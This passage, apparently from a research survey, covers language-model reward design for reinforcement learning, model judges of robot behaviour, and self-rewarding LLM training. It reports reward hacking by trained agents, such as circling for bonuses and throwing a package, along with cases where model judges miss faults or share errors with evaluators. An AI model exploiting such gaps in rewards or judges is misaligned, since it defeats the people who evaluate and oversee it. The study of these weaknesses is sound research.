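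In one run on DoorKey, the model's first reward function gave the agent 0.01 for each step it held the key, so the agent had a reason to delay opening the door. Trial success was 29%. The model replaced this per-step reward with a bonus for progress across the map, and success rose to 67%. Larger milestone bonuses and more rewards for exploring raised it to 78%. In the last revision, the model removed the continuous exploration bonuses and penalised long periods without movement, and success reached 99% in full training.

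Across ten runs, success on DoorKey-8×8 rose from 2.3% without shaping to 58.3% with the model's first attempt and 97.6% after revision. A hand-written reward reached 100%. On KeyCorridor, another task with a key and a locked door, the figures were 11.7%, 31.2% and 86.7%, and the hand-written reward reached only 29.2%.

Results were worse on other tasks. In FourRooms, where the agent only has to find its way between rooms, agents trained without shaping did best. Two of the harder tasks stayed below 1% success with every reward. The paper gives inconsistent results for LavaGap. Its main results report 88.8% success after revision, but a later passage that corrects how the researchers counted successes reports 54.4%, which is below the 64.4% for no shaping. The same kind of counting error could affect any loop that takes its warnings from a success flag.

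### Where the improvement came from

Wang and colleagues varied what the model saw before each revision to test whether it had learned from the training results.

| What the model received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No results (first attempt only) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Success rate and mean reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same numbers and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
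| The numbers, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Numbers alone helped little on DoorKey and seem to have done harm on KeyCorridor. The fixed list accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over numbers alone on DoorKey and nearly four fifths on KeyCorridor. The list is the same for every run. It includes a ban on bonuses on every step, an explanation that action 0 in MiniGrid means "turn left", and a note that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small. These points come from what the researchers knew about how rewards go wrong in this kind of environment, not from the training run.

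The warnings may improve on the list alone, but ten runs were too few to establish this. In one DoorKey run, the list alone ended at 1% success, while the full system reached 100%. If the list alone had also reached 100% in that run, the two averages would have been almost equal.

A further test removed parts of the system one at a time, with only three runs for each version. Without the hacking alarm, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, and the researchers suspect that false alarms had been spoiling good rewards. Without the plateau rule, success on the same task fell from 71% to 18%, even though that rule had never fired. Removing an unused rule doesn't explain a 53-point drop, so the 29-point improvement may be due to chance as well.

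If most of the improvement comes from a fixed list, the model could be given that list from the start. In the strictest comparison, Wang and colleagues put a full description of the environment and a list of design checks into the first prompt. They then compared the first reward with its revised version, using the same starting reward and random seed for each pair.

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first → revised | KeyCorridor, first → revised |
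|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Five of the six averages rose, though, and the experiment had too little power to rule out a benefit. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, revision helped in four of the ten pairs and made no difference in the other six. When only four pairs differ, the test can't give a p-value below 0.125, even before correction. Revision probably does help with some combinations of model and task, but by much less than the rise from 2.3% to 97.6% suggests.

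Selecting between drafts worked about as well as giving warnings. Wang and colleagues gave Haiku the same number of calls and training episodes but had it write two rewards, keep the better one and revise it twice from numbers alone. The averages were higher than with the warnings on both tasks (98.4% against 94.6%, and 61.7% against 46.5%), though again not significantly. One reason is that results depend heavily on the first draft. When they trained five generated rewards on DoorKey with five random seeds each, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. If some drafts work almost perfectly and others almost never work, picking a good one is as effective as repairing a bad one.

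They also classified 49 revised reward functions. In 23, the main fault was an excess of small, repeated rewards, as in the circling case. In another 17, the model was wrong about the environment or its code, for example by confusing the action numbers. A low success rate shows that such an error exists, but documentation is more useful for identifying it.

### False alarms in locomotion

Wang and colleagues also tried the system on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Neither task has a finish line, so the code always reported a success rate of zero, while the mean reward was around 2,000. The hacking alarm therefore went off in every round. The model responded as instructed and removed parts of the reward that had been working.

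The researchers then replaced the alarm with rules that use only the return. One warns if the average return in the second half of a trial is less than 90% of the average in the first half, and the other warns if the two averages differ by less than 5%. The false hacking warnings stopped, but the robots' performance hardly improved. HalfCheetah's average return was 2,215 after revision and 2,190 with the first attempt. Hopper's was 472, while an agent that trained on the default reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 reached 882. Hopper evidently needed more training, which revising the reward could not provide.

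Rules of this kind come closest to training feedback in the strict sense, and they can detect a reward under which learning is unstable or has stalled. Neither rule would detect the circling agent in DoorKey, because its return rises steadily while it learns to circle.

### Testing a reward on old attempts

Training an agent on every revised reward takes a lot of computation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, designed CARD to avoid some of that training by testing each new reward on recordings from earlier training runs. Some recorded attempts succeeded and others failed, so a sensible reward should give the successes more. CARD computes each recording's average reward per step and counts how often successes score higher than failures. If the share exceeds a threshold, CARD trains an agent on the new reward. Otherwise,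 it skips training and shows the language model how the reward misranked the recordings.

Sun and colleagues use the average reward per step because an episode usually ends when the agent succeeds, so failures last longer and can accumulate more reward. But an agent maximises total reward, and the extra length is why some failures earn more than success. The DoorKey reward with the forward bonus would pass CARD's check because solving the task earns 1.36 over 30 steps, or about 0.045 per step, while moving in tight circles earns 6.40 over 640 steps, or 0.01 per step. Comparing totals would have caught the fault. The two methods agree when every episode of a task has the same length.

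The check also requires each recording to be labeled as a success or failure. Sun and colleagues describe CARD as working without human feedback. No one comments on individual runs, but the benchmark's success test labels every recording. CARD also reports the success rate to the model during training, along with the values of the reward's components, much as Eureka does.

In one case study, a robot arm had to unlock a door. After the first round of training, the model received the learning curves and recordings, adjusted the weights and added a reward for rotation, but neither change helped. In the next round, it was also told that successful attempts should earn more than failed ones. It then added a large reward for completing the task, reworked the gripping reward and removed the rotation reward, and the success rate rose considerably. Because several things changed at once, the cause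 is uncertain, but the obvious candidate is the completion reward, which copies the success test into the reward function.

On three robot tasks, performance fell when Sun and colleagues withheld any one of the three kinds of feedback (learning curves, recordings or rankings), though the size of the drop varied. On two of nine tasks, a third round of revision made the results considerably worse, perhaps because the model kept editing a reward that was already good.

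### Does the content of the feedback matter?

In *PCGRLLM*, Baek, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on a different kind of task, with an agent designing levels for a dungeon game. The language model GPT-4o read a short story, such as one in which the player must meet a bat on the way to a key, and wrote a reward for the agent. A path-finding program then checked whether a player in the finished level would meet the bat. In the full system, the model also examined the finished levels, described one problem and revised the reward to address it.

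| Feedback | Score after round 1 | Score after round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 0.287 |
| General advice unrelated to the levels | 0.301 | 0.398 |
| Specific comments on the levels | 0.009 | 0.427 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that specific feedback plays a critical role, but their results support this less firmly than they suggest. Advice unrelated to the levels ended only 0.03 behind comments based on them. Scores with specific feedback improved by far the most, but they also started near zero, and the large differences after round 1 show how much chance affects these scores. In MiniGrid, too, general guidance in the form of a fixed fault list provided much of the benefit.

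The search relied on the path-finding program even when the model received no feedback, because the program's score decided which earlier reward to revise. When Baek and colleagues let the language model score the levels instead, feedback stopped helping. Feedback had raised performance by 0.162 and 0.090 in two versions of the search with the program's scores, but performance fell by 0.211 and 0.056 with the model's. Here too the starting points differed widely, but the final scores were lower in both versions.

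Rewards that people wrote for the four stories averaged 0.422, almost the same as the 0.420 for the best version of the system. The human-written rewards did better on stories about meeting monsters, and the system did much better on stories that required a locked door between the player and the treasure.

### Rewards that fit only one learner

A person who revises a reward until training goes well may be fitting it to the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data. Write $M_D(r)$ for the average task score when a set of learners $D$ trains on reward $r$. A reward $r_1$ is overfitted to the learners $D_1$ that its designer used if some other reward $r_2$ does worse with them but better over a wider set $D$:

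$$M_{D_1}(r_1) > M_{D_1}(r_2) \quad \text{but} \quad M_{D}(r_1) < M_{D}(r_2)$$

They tested for it in a slightly modified version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, known as Hungry Thirsty. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. As before, it can't eat while thirsty, and the task score is the number of steps, here out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

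A reward in this world assigns a number to each of the agent's four possible states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Booth and colleagues let each number take nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded rewards that gave a hungry agent at least as much as a fed one, since the best policy would obviously be to stay at the water. This left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each and repeated the experiment with different discount factors and learning rates.

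They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, τ was 0.07, so only about 54% of pairs of rewards came in the same order under both. The other changes of discount factor and learning rate gave values between 0.04 and 0.12. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced about 13,000 fed steps over all of training with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 with 0.8.

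Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. This experiment used only 107 rewards, all written by experts and correct in at least the easy layouts. Most pairs of algorithms ranked them in nearly unrelated orders, and the highest τ was 0.25, between PPO and A2C. The best reward for both was the task score itself. In the most extreme case, a reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When Booth and colleagues repeated that comparison with 30 new agents for each algorithm, the gap was smaller but still large, at roughly 139,000 against 15,000. Some narrowing was expected because the case had been chosen for being extreme.

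They counted fed steps over the whole of training, so a reward that led to a good policy slowly scored worse than one that led there quickly. The differences between learners therefore partly reflected speed. Even so, a loop that revises rewards from one learner's results receives much the same mixture of information and can't determine which part will carry over to another learner.

### How experts get it wrong

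Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and they knew the task score the researchers would use to judge them. All the available algorithms could learn from that score directly, yet 97% of participants added their own shaping. Participants tried about four different rewards on average.

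Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, meaning they had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000. This definition of overfitting is broad, because a much worse result with any of the three algorithms counts, whichever algorithm the participant had chosen.

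The more serious problem was the 53% whose rewards favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout. One of them, known as P25, reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to have drunk than to have eaten. That led to these values:

| Situation | P25's reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
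| Neither | 1.0 |

P25's reward ranks situations quite reasonably, but the best policy under it is to drink forever, which gives a task score of zero. On the smaller of the study's two grids, with the food nine steps from the water, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step, or 60 over an episode. An agent that goes for food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way, then about 10 from eating for some ten steps until it becomes thirsty, and then loses 9 on the walk back. That is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. The true figure is lower, because the agent has only a 39% chance of covering nine steps without becoming thirsty.

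Most of the experts (83%) graded situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. P23 noticed the problem, remarking that rewarding a hungry agent for not being thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect the reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet one of P23's own reward functions, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives 0.5 for that situation. With the food three steps away, the same rough calculation gives about 0.7 per step for eating and 0.5 for drinking, so the agent behaves well. At nine steps, the two are about equal before counting failed trips, and the agent stays at the water.

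The researchers placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent. If a participant saw only layouts where the two were close together, the returns, the behaviour and even the task score would not have revealed that a reward failed at longer distances. Among the experts, 83% wrote rewards that were correct when the food and water were close together, and 47% wrote rewards that were correct in every layout.

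Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two rewards, one to state the task and one to serve as an adjustable setting of the learning algorithm. P25 could then have kept changing the four numbers freely, because any agent that never left the water would have received a score of zero under the separate statement of the task.

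## Letting a model judge the behaviour

For some tasks, writing a task score is as hard as writing the reward. People recognise good sportsmanship in a racing driver, for example, but no variable in a simulator records it. Several recent systems therefore search without a task score. They show recordings of each trained agent to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and ask it how well the behaviour fits a written instruction.

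*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adapts Singh and colleagues' formula by replacing the task score with a measure of how well a policy follows the instruction. The search has only a model's estimate of that measure, so its results depend on how accurate the estimate is.

### Subtasks, frames and failure summaries

Lee and colleagues' system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), uses GPT-5 both to write rewards and to judge behaviour. In one of its tasks, a simulated humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact with it. RDA works like this:

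1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the environment's code, looks at a picture of the scene, and divides the task into subtasks. It wrote seven for the package, including placing both hands on the rear face of the box.
2. It writes four or eight candidate rewards, depending on the benchmark. Each is a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
3. RDA records three episodes per policy. For each episode, GPT-5 receives a series of still images along with the values of the reward's terms. It describes what the agent did in each subtask and gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0.
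4. The average of these scores ranks the candidates. GPT-5 also summarises the failures that recur across episodes.
5. GPT-5 may reword one subtask. It then revises the best reward to address the failures, and the next round begins, sometimes from the best policy so far.

A search runs for five rounds. In one round of the package task, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and pushed it that way. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both palms. It then changed the reward for moving the box forward to

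$$r'_{\text{forward}} = r_{\text{forward}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}}),$$

where each $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how well that hand is placed. A humanoid with only one hand on the box now earns almost nothing for moving it. Unlike potential-based shaping, this edit can change which behaviour earns the highest return. The benchmark's success test could not have prompted it, because that test checks only whether the box is within 10 centimetres of the target.

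The judge can also help when a reward is merely hard to learn from. In another task, a robot arm had to plug in a charger, but it carried the charger to the socket and hovered there. GPT-5 flagged that the position term had levelled off at about 0.72, so pushing further would add little reward. The revised reward included a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre.

### The package that Eureka's agent threw

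Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks and four HumanoidBench tasks, giving both systems the same language model, instructions and computing budget. They report a success rate, from the benchmark's own test, and an alignment rate. For the alignment rate, GPT-4.1 watches videos of the trained policy and rates how well the policy follows the instruction on a scale of 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to 0 to 1.

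On the tabletop tasks, RDA was slightly ahead on both measures, with an alignment rate of 0.95 against 0.87 and a success rate of 0.90 against 0.87. It was also the only method that ever plugged in the charger. The humanoid tasks separated the two systems more clearly:

| Humanoid task | Alignment, RDA | Alignment, Eureka | Success, RDA | Success, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
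| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and leave | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Both systems almost always moved the package to the target, but Eureka's agent threw it and RDA's agent pushed it. Eureka's loop used the success rate and statistics about the reward, and throwing the package can score as well on those as pushing it. RDA's loop had pictures of the throw and an instruction that ruled out throwing.

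To find out which part of RDA mattered, Lee and colleagues added its parts to Eureka one at a time on the charger and package tasks. Starting each round from the previous best policy raised average alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35, and success from 0.50 to 0.55. Adding the visual analysis raised alignment to 0.82 and success to 0.83. The gain in success is more convincing because the benchmark measures success without relying on a model's judgement.

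### A second model as examiner

RDA uses GPT-5's ratings to select rewards, and GPT-4.1 then evaluates the result. Lee and colleagues used a different model for the evaluation to reduce bias, but both are OpenAI models that receive an instruction for the same task and frames from the same kind of video. If both models miss the same errors, RDA can select a policy that benefits from this, and GPT-4.1 will also rate that policy too highly. Eureka doesn't use a model's ratings to select rewards, so it doesn't get this advantage. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its own model judges, whose errors may be correlated because they use the same evidence and scoring guide.

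The basketball task suggests that this concern is real. RDA's policy got the highest possible alignment rate although it never scored a basket. Lee and colleagues' rating scale gives the top mark only if the agent achieves the goal. They observed that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the agent from trying to throw it. This task accounts for more than half of RDA's lead over Eureka in alignment on the humanoid tasks. Without it, the averages are 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka.

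The paper describes dividing each rating by 5, which can't produce a value below 0.2, but it reports alignment rates as low as 0.00 without explanation. The researchers must have scaled the ratings in some other way.

The package result is more secure, since throwing and pushing are easy to tell apart on video. But Lee and colleagues report no human ratings of alignment, and other work shows that model judges can miss large differences. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' ratings of a four-legged robot's trot with measurements from the simulator. The judges gave a policy from an older method, Language to Rewards, 4.61 out of 5, but its measured accuracy was only 9.8%. Eureka's policy got 4.67 and 79.6%. The judges barely distinguished the two policies, although the accuracy figure multiplies several quantities, including speed and the timing of footfalls, so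 a single fault could make it very low. Across the study's seven tasks, the judges gave Language to Rewards the highest average rating of the five existing methods, although it also did badly on the simulator's measurements for the robot's other two gaits.

Human raters also evaluated ROOT, a reward search guided by a video-language model. They preferred its behaviour in 51–63% of comparisons with other methods, where an even split would be 50%. So they saw some of the improvement shown in the model judges' evaluations, but they were far from unanimous.

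Models still make errors on simpler questions. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes, and agreed with the human verdict on 78. In examples from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked, and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

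### Ranking racing drivers in pairs

A judge can also compare two agents instead of scoring each one. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used this approach in a realistic racing game, with the deliberately vague instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then used video and driving data to compare all ten pairs of agents, and a Bradley–Terry model converted its preferences into a ranking. One of the researchers watched the winning agent and wrote comments on it. GPT-4o received these comments and the winning reward for the next round.

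The system tested all ten rewards against earlier preferences to choose five for training, much as CARD tests rewards on old recordings. This filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 preferences to predict later ones comfortably better than chance, and it had at most 30 even in the last round.

The researchers compared the finished agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. An agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents.

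| Version | Valid agents | Agents that beat Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five trained rewards per round, a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The first and third versions used the same judge to select agents and differed only in who wrote the comments. The fully automated version could produce an excellent driver, but seven of its ten agents broke the limits on contact or leaving the track. The gap between 10 and 3 compliant agents is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few runs. Having the model select agents was not enough on its own to keep the search within these limits.

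This happened even though the judge agreed with people fairly well. Ten people familiar with the game compared pairs of agents from the experiment. They agreed with one another 79% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time. It agreed with them 71% of the time when given only driving data, such as speed and position, and 63% when given only video, which was all the people had watched. Much of its agreement with people therefore came from the driving data.

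Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also asked for two unusual driving styles, racing entirely in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People who watched judged that a single search was enough to produce each style. Nobody had written a reward for either style in the game before, so the results show what a model judge can do when no task score exists.

### A search that never saw the score

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides better evidence for model judges, because it measures the finished policies by a task score that the search didn't use. Its method ERA-U differs from ERA-S only in ranking candidates by a judge's rating, and it makes five changes to RDA. The model describes its design idea before writing the code. The judge scores on a continuous scale and receives data on the simulator's state as well as images. The search replaces its current best reward only if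 a new one beats it, and each training run keeps the version of the policy with the highest return under that run's reward. Claude Opus 5 both wrote the rewards and judged the behaviour.

ERA-U had the second-highest rating of the eight methods, behind only ERA-S. It ranked clearly above RDA and every published method that used the task score except REvolve, over which its lead was presumably too small to be certain. On these benchmarks, then, a good search with a model judge can do better than a less effective search with a task score, although the score still helps when everything else is equal.

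However, the researchers used task success to design ERA-U. They tried 24 versions on four Meta-World tasks, measured how often the resulting policies succeeded, and used those success rates to decide which changes to keep. During its own search, each version ranked candidates by a model's rating and did not use success rates. The versions' success rates ranged from 0.17 below RDA's to 0.21 above it. Without these results, the researchers would have had little basis for choosing among the versions.

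ERA-S and ERA-U still ranked first and second when the researchers left out the four tasks, and again when they left out all seven tasks used at any point in development, so the result isn't circular. A design chosen using scores on a few tasks can therefore work on similar tasks whose scores weren't used to choose it. But the researchers needed scores on those other tasks to know that it had worked.

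### What two people saw in 257 clips

The same researchers checked whether a high score meant the robot had done what a person would want. Two of them rated 257 clips from 22 tasks without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's score for the same episode, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation uses the same scale as Kendall's τ.

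| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. On the Assistax care tasks, the raters' judgements were more favourable than the score. The raters saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but at that camera distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right place. The score was probably more accurate because it used the simulator's data on position and contact.

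On HumanoidBench, the raters' judgements were much harsher than the score, which here was the reference reward. A policy earns this reward in walking by staying upright and moving forward at the right speed, and in crawling by staying low and moving through a tunnel. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Of the 73 naturalness ratings they gave on this benchmark, 70 were the lowest possible. The raters saw a fault that the reward did not capture, and a competent model judge might have seen it too.

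A low score and a low human rating therefore don't always indicate the same fault, and neither measure is better on every task. The scratching arm applied over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That force isn't visible on video, so a person or a model watching the clip could easily have approved of the policy, which the reference reward also scored well.

The researchers also compared the ratings from people and from the judge, Opus 5, with the benchmark scores. The human ratings differed from the scores by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was good or bad. The judge's average error was about the same as the humans' on low-scoring policies and slightly smaller on middling ones, but it rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring ones. Some of this may not be error, since a policy can get a high HumanoidBench score without deserving it. But the human ratings did not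 differ more from the scores on those policies.

As a search goes on, the candidates improve and become harder for the judge to compare. In early rounds, the judge only has to distinguish a robot that reaches the drawer from one that falls short. Later it has to choose between two robots that both open the drawer most of the time, which is where its ratings are least reliable. The researchers suggest that this could limit how good a policy such a search can find.

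Some of the judge's mistakes came from its inputs. In several clips, the camera angle hid the outcome the judge was supposed to assess, but the judge scored them anyway. People noticed this when they watched the clips, and the researchers re-recorded them from other angles. The researchers also found that some task descriptions were inaccurate. A loop without people would have kept revising rewards based on those scores and descriptions.

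### How much two raters can establish

Both raters co-wrote the paper, knew what the study was for and knew the tasks better than most people would. Only 24 clips had completion ratings from both raters, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both rated naturalness on 17 clips, with a correlation of 0.54, so even two colleagues often disagreed about whether a movement looked right. The correlation for Assistax could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. The study tested only one judge model.

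The exact correlations are therefore uncertain, but some of the findings don't depend on them. Few people would dispute the raters' verdict that a humanoid flailing its limbs isn't walking normally. The hand-written hopping and rocking policies confirm the fault in the reference rewards without any ratings. The evidence that the judge errs more on good policies is weaker, and a study with more raters and several judge models could well change that finding.

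### The people behind the judge

A model judge can correct faults that training results alone can't reveal, because it compares the behaviour with something outside the reward. For the package task, this was partly a written instruction, which Lee and colleagues supplied because HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions. The detailed version told the humanoid to put both hands behind the box and move it smoothly. If they had asked only for the package to reach the target, a throw would have satisfied the instruction, and the judge would have had much less basis for faulting the throw.

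The prompt for RDA's judge also includes a general instruction to look for unnatural or unintended behaviour, such as crawling. The judge has indirect access to the benchmark's definition of success as well. GPT-5 reads the success condition in the environment's code and adds a large bonus for meeting it to the reward, and the judge sees whether the agent earned that bonus. In the charger task, the judge cited the missing bonus as evidence that the arm had not inserted the plug. RDA doesn't rank candidates by success rate, but the human-written success test still influences its ratings.

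The judge uses reward values, so it is less independent than it appears and only partly provides the outside report needed when a reward is badly written. RDA's judge relied on the hand-contact term to decide that the humanoid's grip was weak. If GPT-5 had calculated that term incorrectly, the judge could have repeated the mistake. The loop can also change its own standard, because after each round it may reword the subtasks used to score behaviour. In the package example, the new wording was stricter, and the original instruction stayed in the prompt as a check. But scores of 0.8 in the first and fifth rounds may refer to different lists of subtasks.

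Giving the judge more data addresses some of its weaknesses. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of the robot and the objects along with the video, and found that its progress scores matched people's ratings well. Driving data similarly helped the Gran Turismo judge. However, someone has to decide which data to include. Contact force data could have allowed the judge to flag the arm pressing on the patient, but only if someone had thought to record it and the judge could tell how much force a person can bear.

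The Gran Turismo instruction mentions standard racing rules but doesn't list them or define sportsmanship. GPT-4.1 had to rely on what it had learned about both from the human-made text and images in its training data. This saves the designer from specifying every detail, and it probably works best for activities that people often describe or film. But the designer may not know which standard the judge is using. Two people could interpret "good sportsmanship" differently, and the model will apply one interpretation without confirming it with either of them.

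## Language models trained on rewards they generate themselves

Some methods for training language models do without even a model judge that compares behaviour with an instruction. They give the model questions without answers and calculate the reward from what the model writes, or from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. The formula for the reward stays fixed, but the rewards it produces change as the model changes. This is about as close as experiments come to training feedback in the strict sense. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, so researchers can check afterwards whether the model really improved.

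### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), let the model vote. It writes $N$ solutions to each question, and a program extracts their final answers $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_N$. The most common answer becomes the label $\tilde y$, and each solution earns 1 if it agrees with the label and 0 otherwise:

$$\tilde y = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = \tilde y]$$

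A standard algorithm then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 and the model writes ten solutions.

| Ten answers | Label | Reward minus average, for 12 | Reward minus average, for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six say 12, four say 15 | 12 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Five say 15, four say 12, one says 20 | 15 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

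If six of ten sampled solutions reach the right answer, rewarding the most common answer makes the model more likely to give the right one. But if only four are right and five share the same wrong answer, training reinforces the error and makes the model less accurate. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote also discards information, since an answer that wins narrowly gets the same label as one that wins by a wide margin.

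He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ set the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised each round's reward, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p \, e^{1/\beta}}{p \, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds on the majority answer by about 2.7. In the second row of the table, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds, while that of the right answer falls from 40% to 4%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. According to their theorem, if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, the model eventually gives that answer every time.

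Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another the other 40%, the more common answer wins outright in 63% of ten-sample votes and about 93% of 64-sample votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates errors that come from having few samples from errors that cannot in general be identified or corrected without outside supervision.

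### Confidence as the reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence instead of agreement. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary $V$. Their method, Intuitor, measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread, and uses the average as the reward for an output $o$:

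$$u(o) = -\frac{1}{|o| \, |V|} \sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \sum_{j=1}^{|V|} \log\big(|V| \, p_{ij}\big)$$

Here $|o|$ is the length of the output in tokens and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, the reward is 0 when the probability is split evenly, 0.51 when it is split 90–10 and 1.61 when it is split 99–1. The reward is the same whichever token has the 99%, so a confident error is rewarded as much as an equally confident correct step.

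The method relies on models' tendency to be less confident about problems they can't solve. Unlike voting, it doesn't require extracting a final answer, so it can also score a program or an essay.

### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained models on each benchmark's questions without the answers, sampling 64 responses per question for the vote. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

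| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

On MATH-500, the Qwen model improved almost as much as it did when trained on the correct answers to the same questions. On AMC, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes, because the votes improved along with the model.

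Intuitor, a method from Zhao and colleagues that rewards a model for its own confidence, also produced gains. Training Qwen2.5-3B this way on 7,500 mathematics problems raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%. Accuracy reached 63.6% both when the reward was for correct answers and when it was for matching the model's own most common answer. On a code-writing test, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct mathematical answers lowered it to 8.5%.

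At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels chosen by vote were right, but 92% of the rewards were the same as the correct answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". For example, one of ten solutions might be right, while two share a wrong answer and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks the shared answer, so the seven correctly earn zero, but the two wrong solutions that match it earn a reward and the right one earns nothing. Training can therefore reinforce a wrong answer to a question even when most of the rewards are correct.

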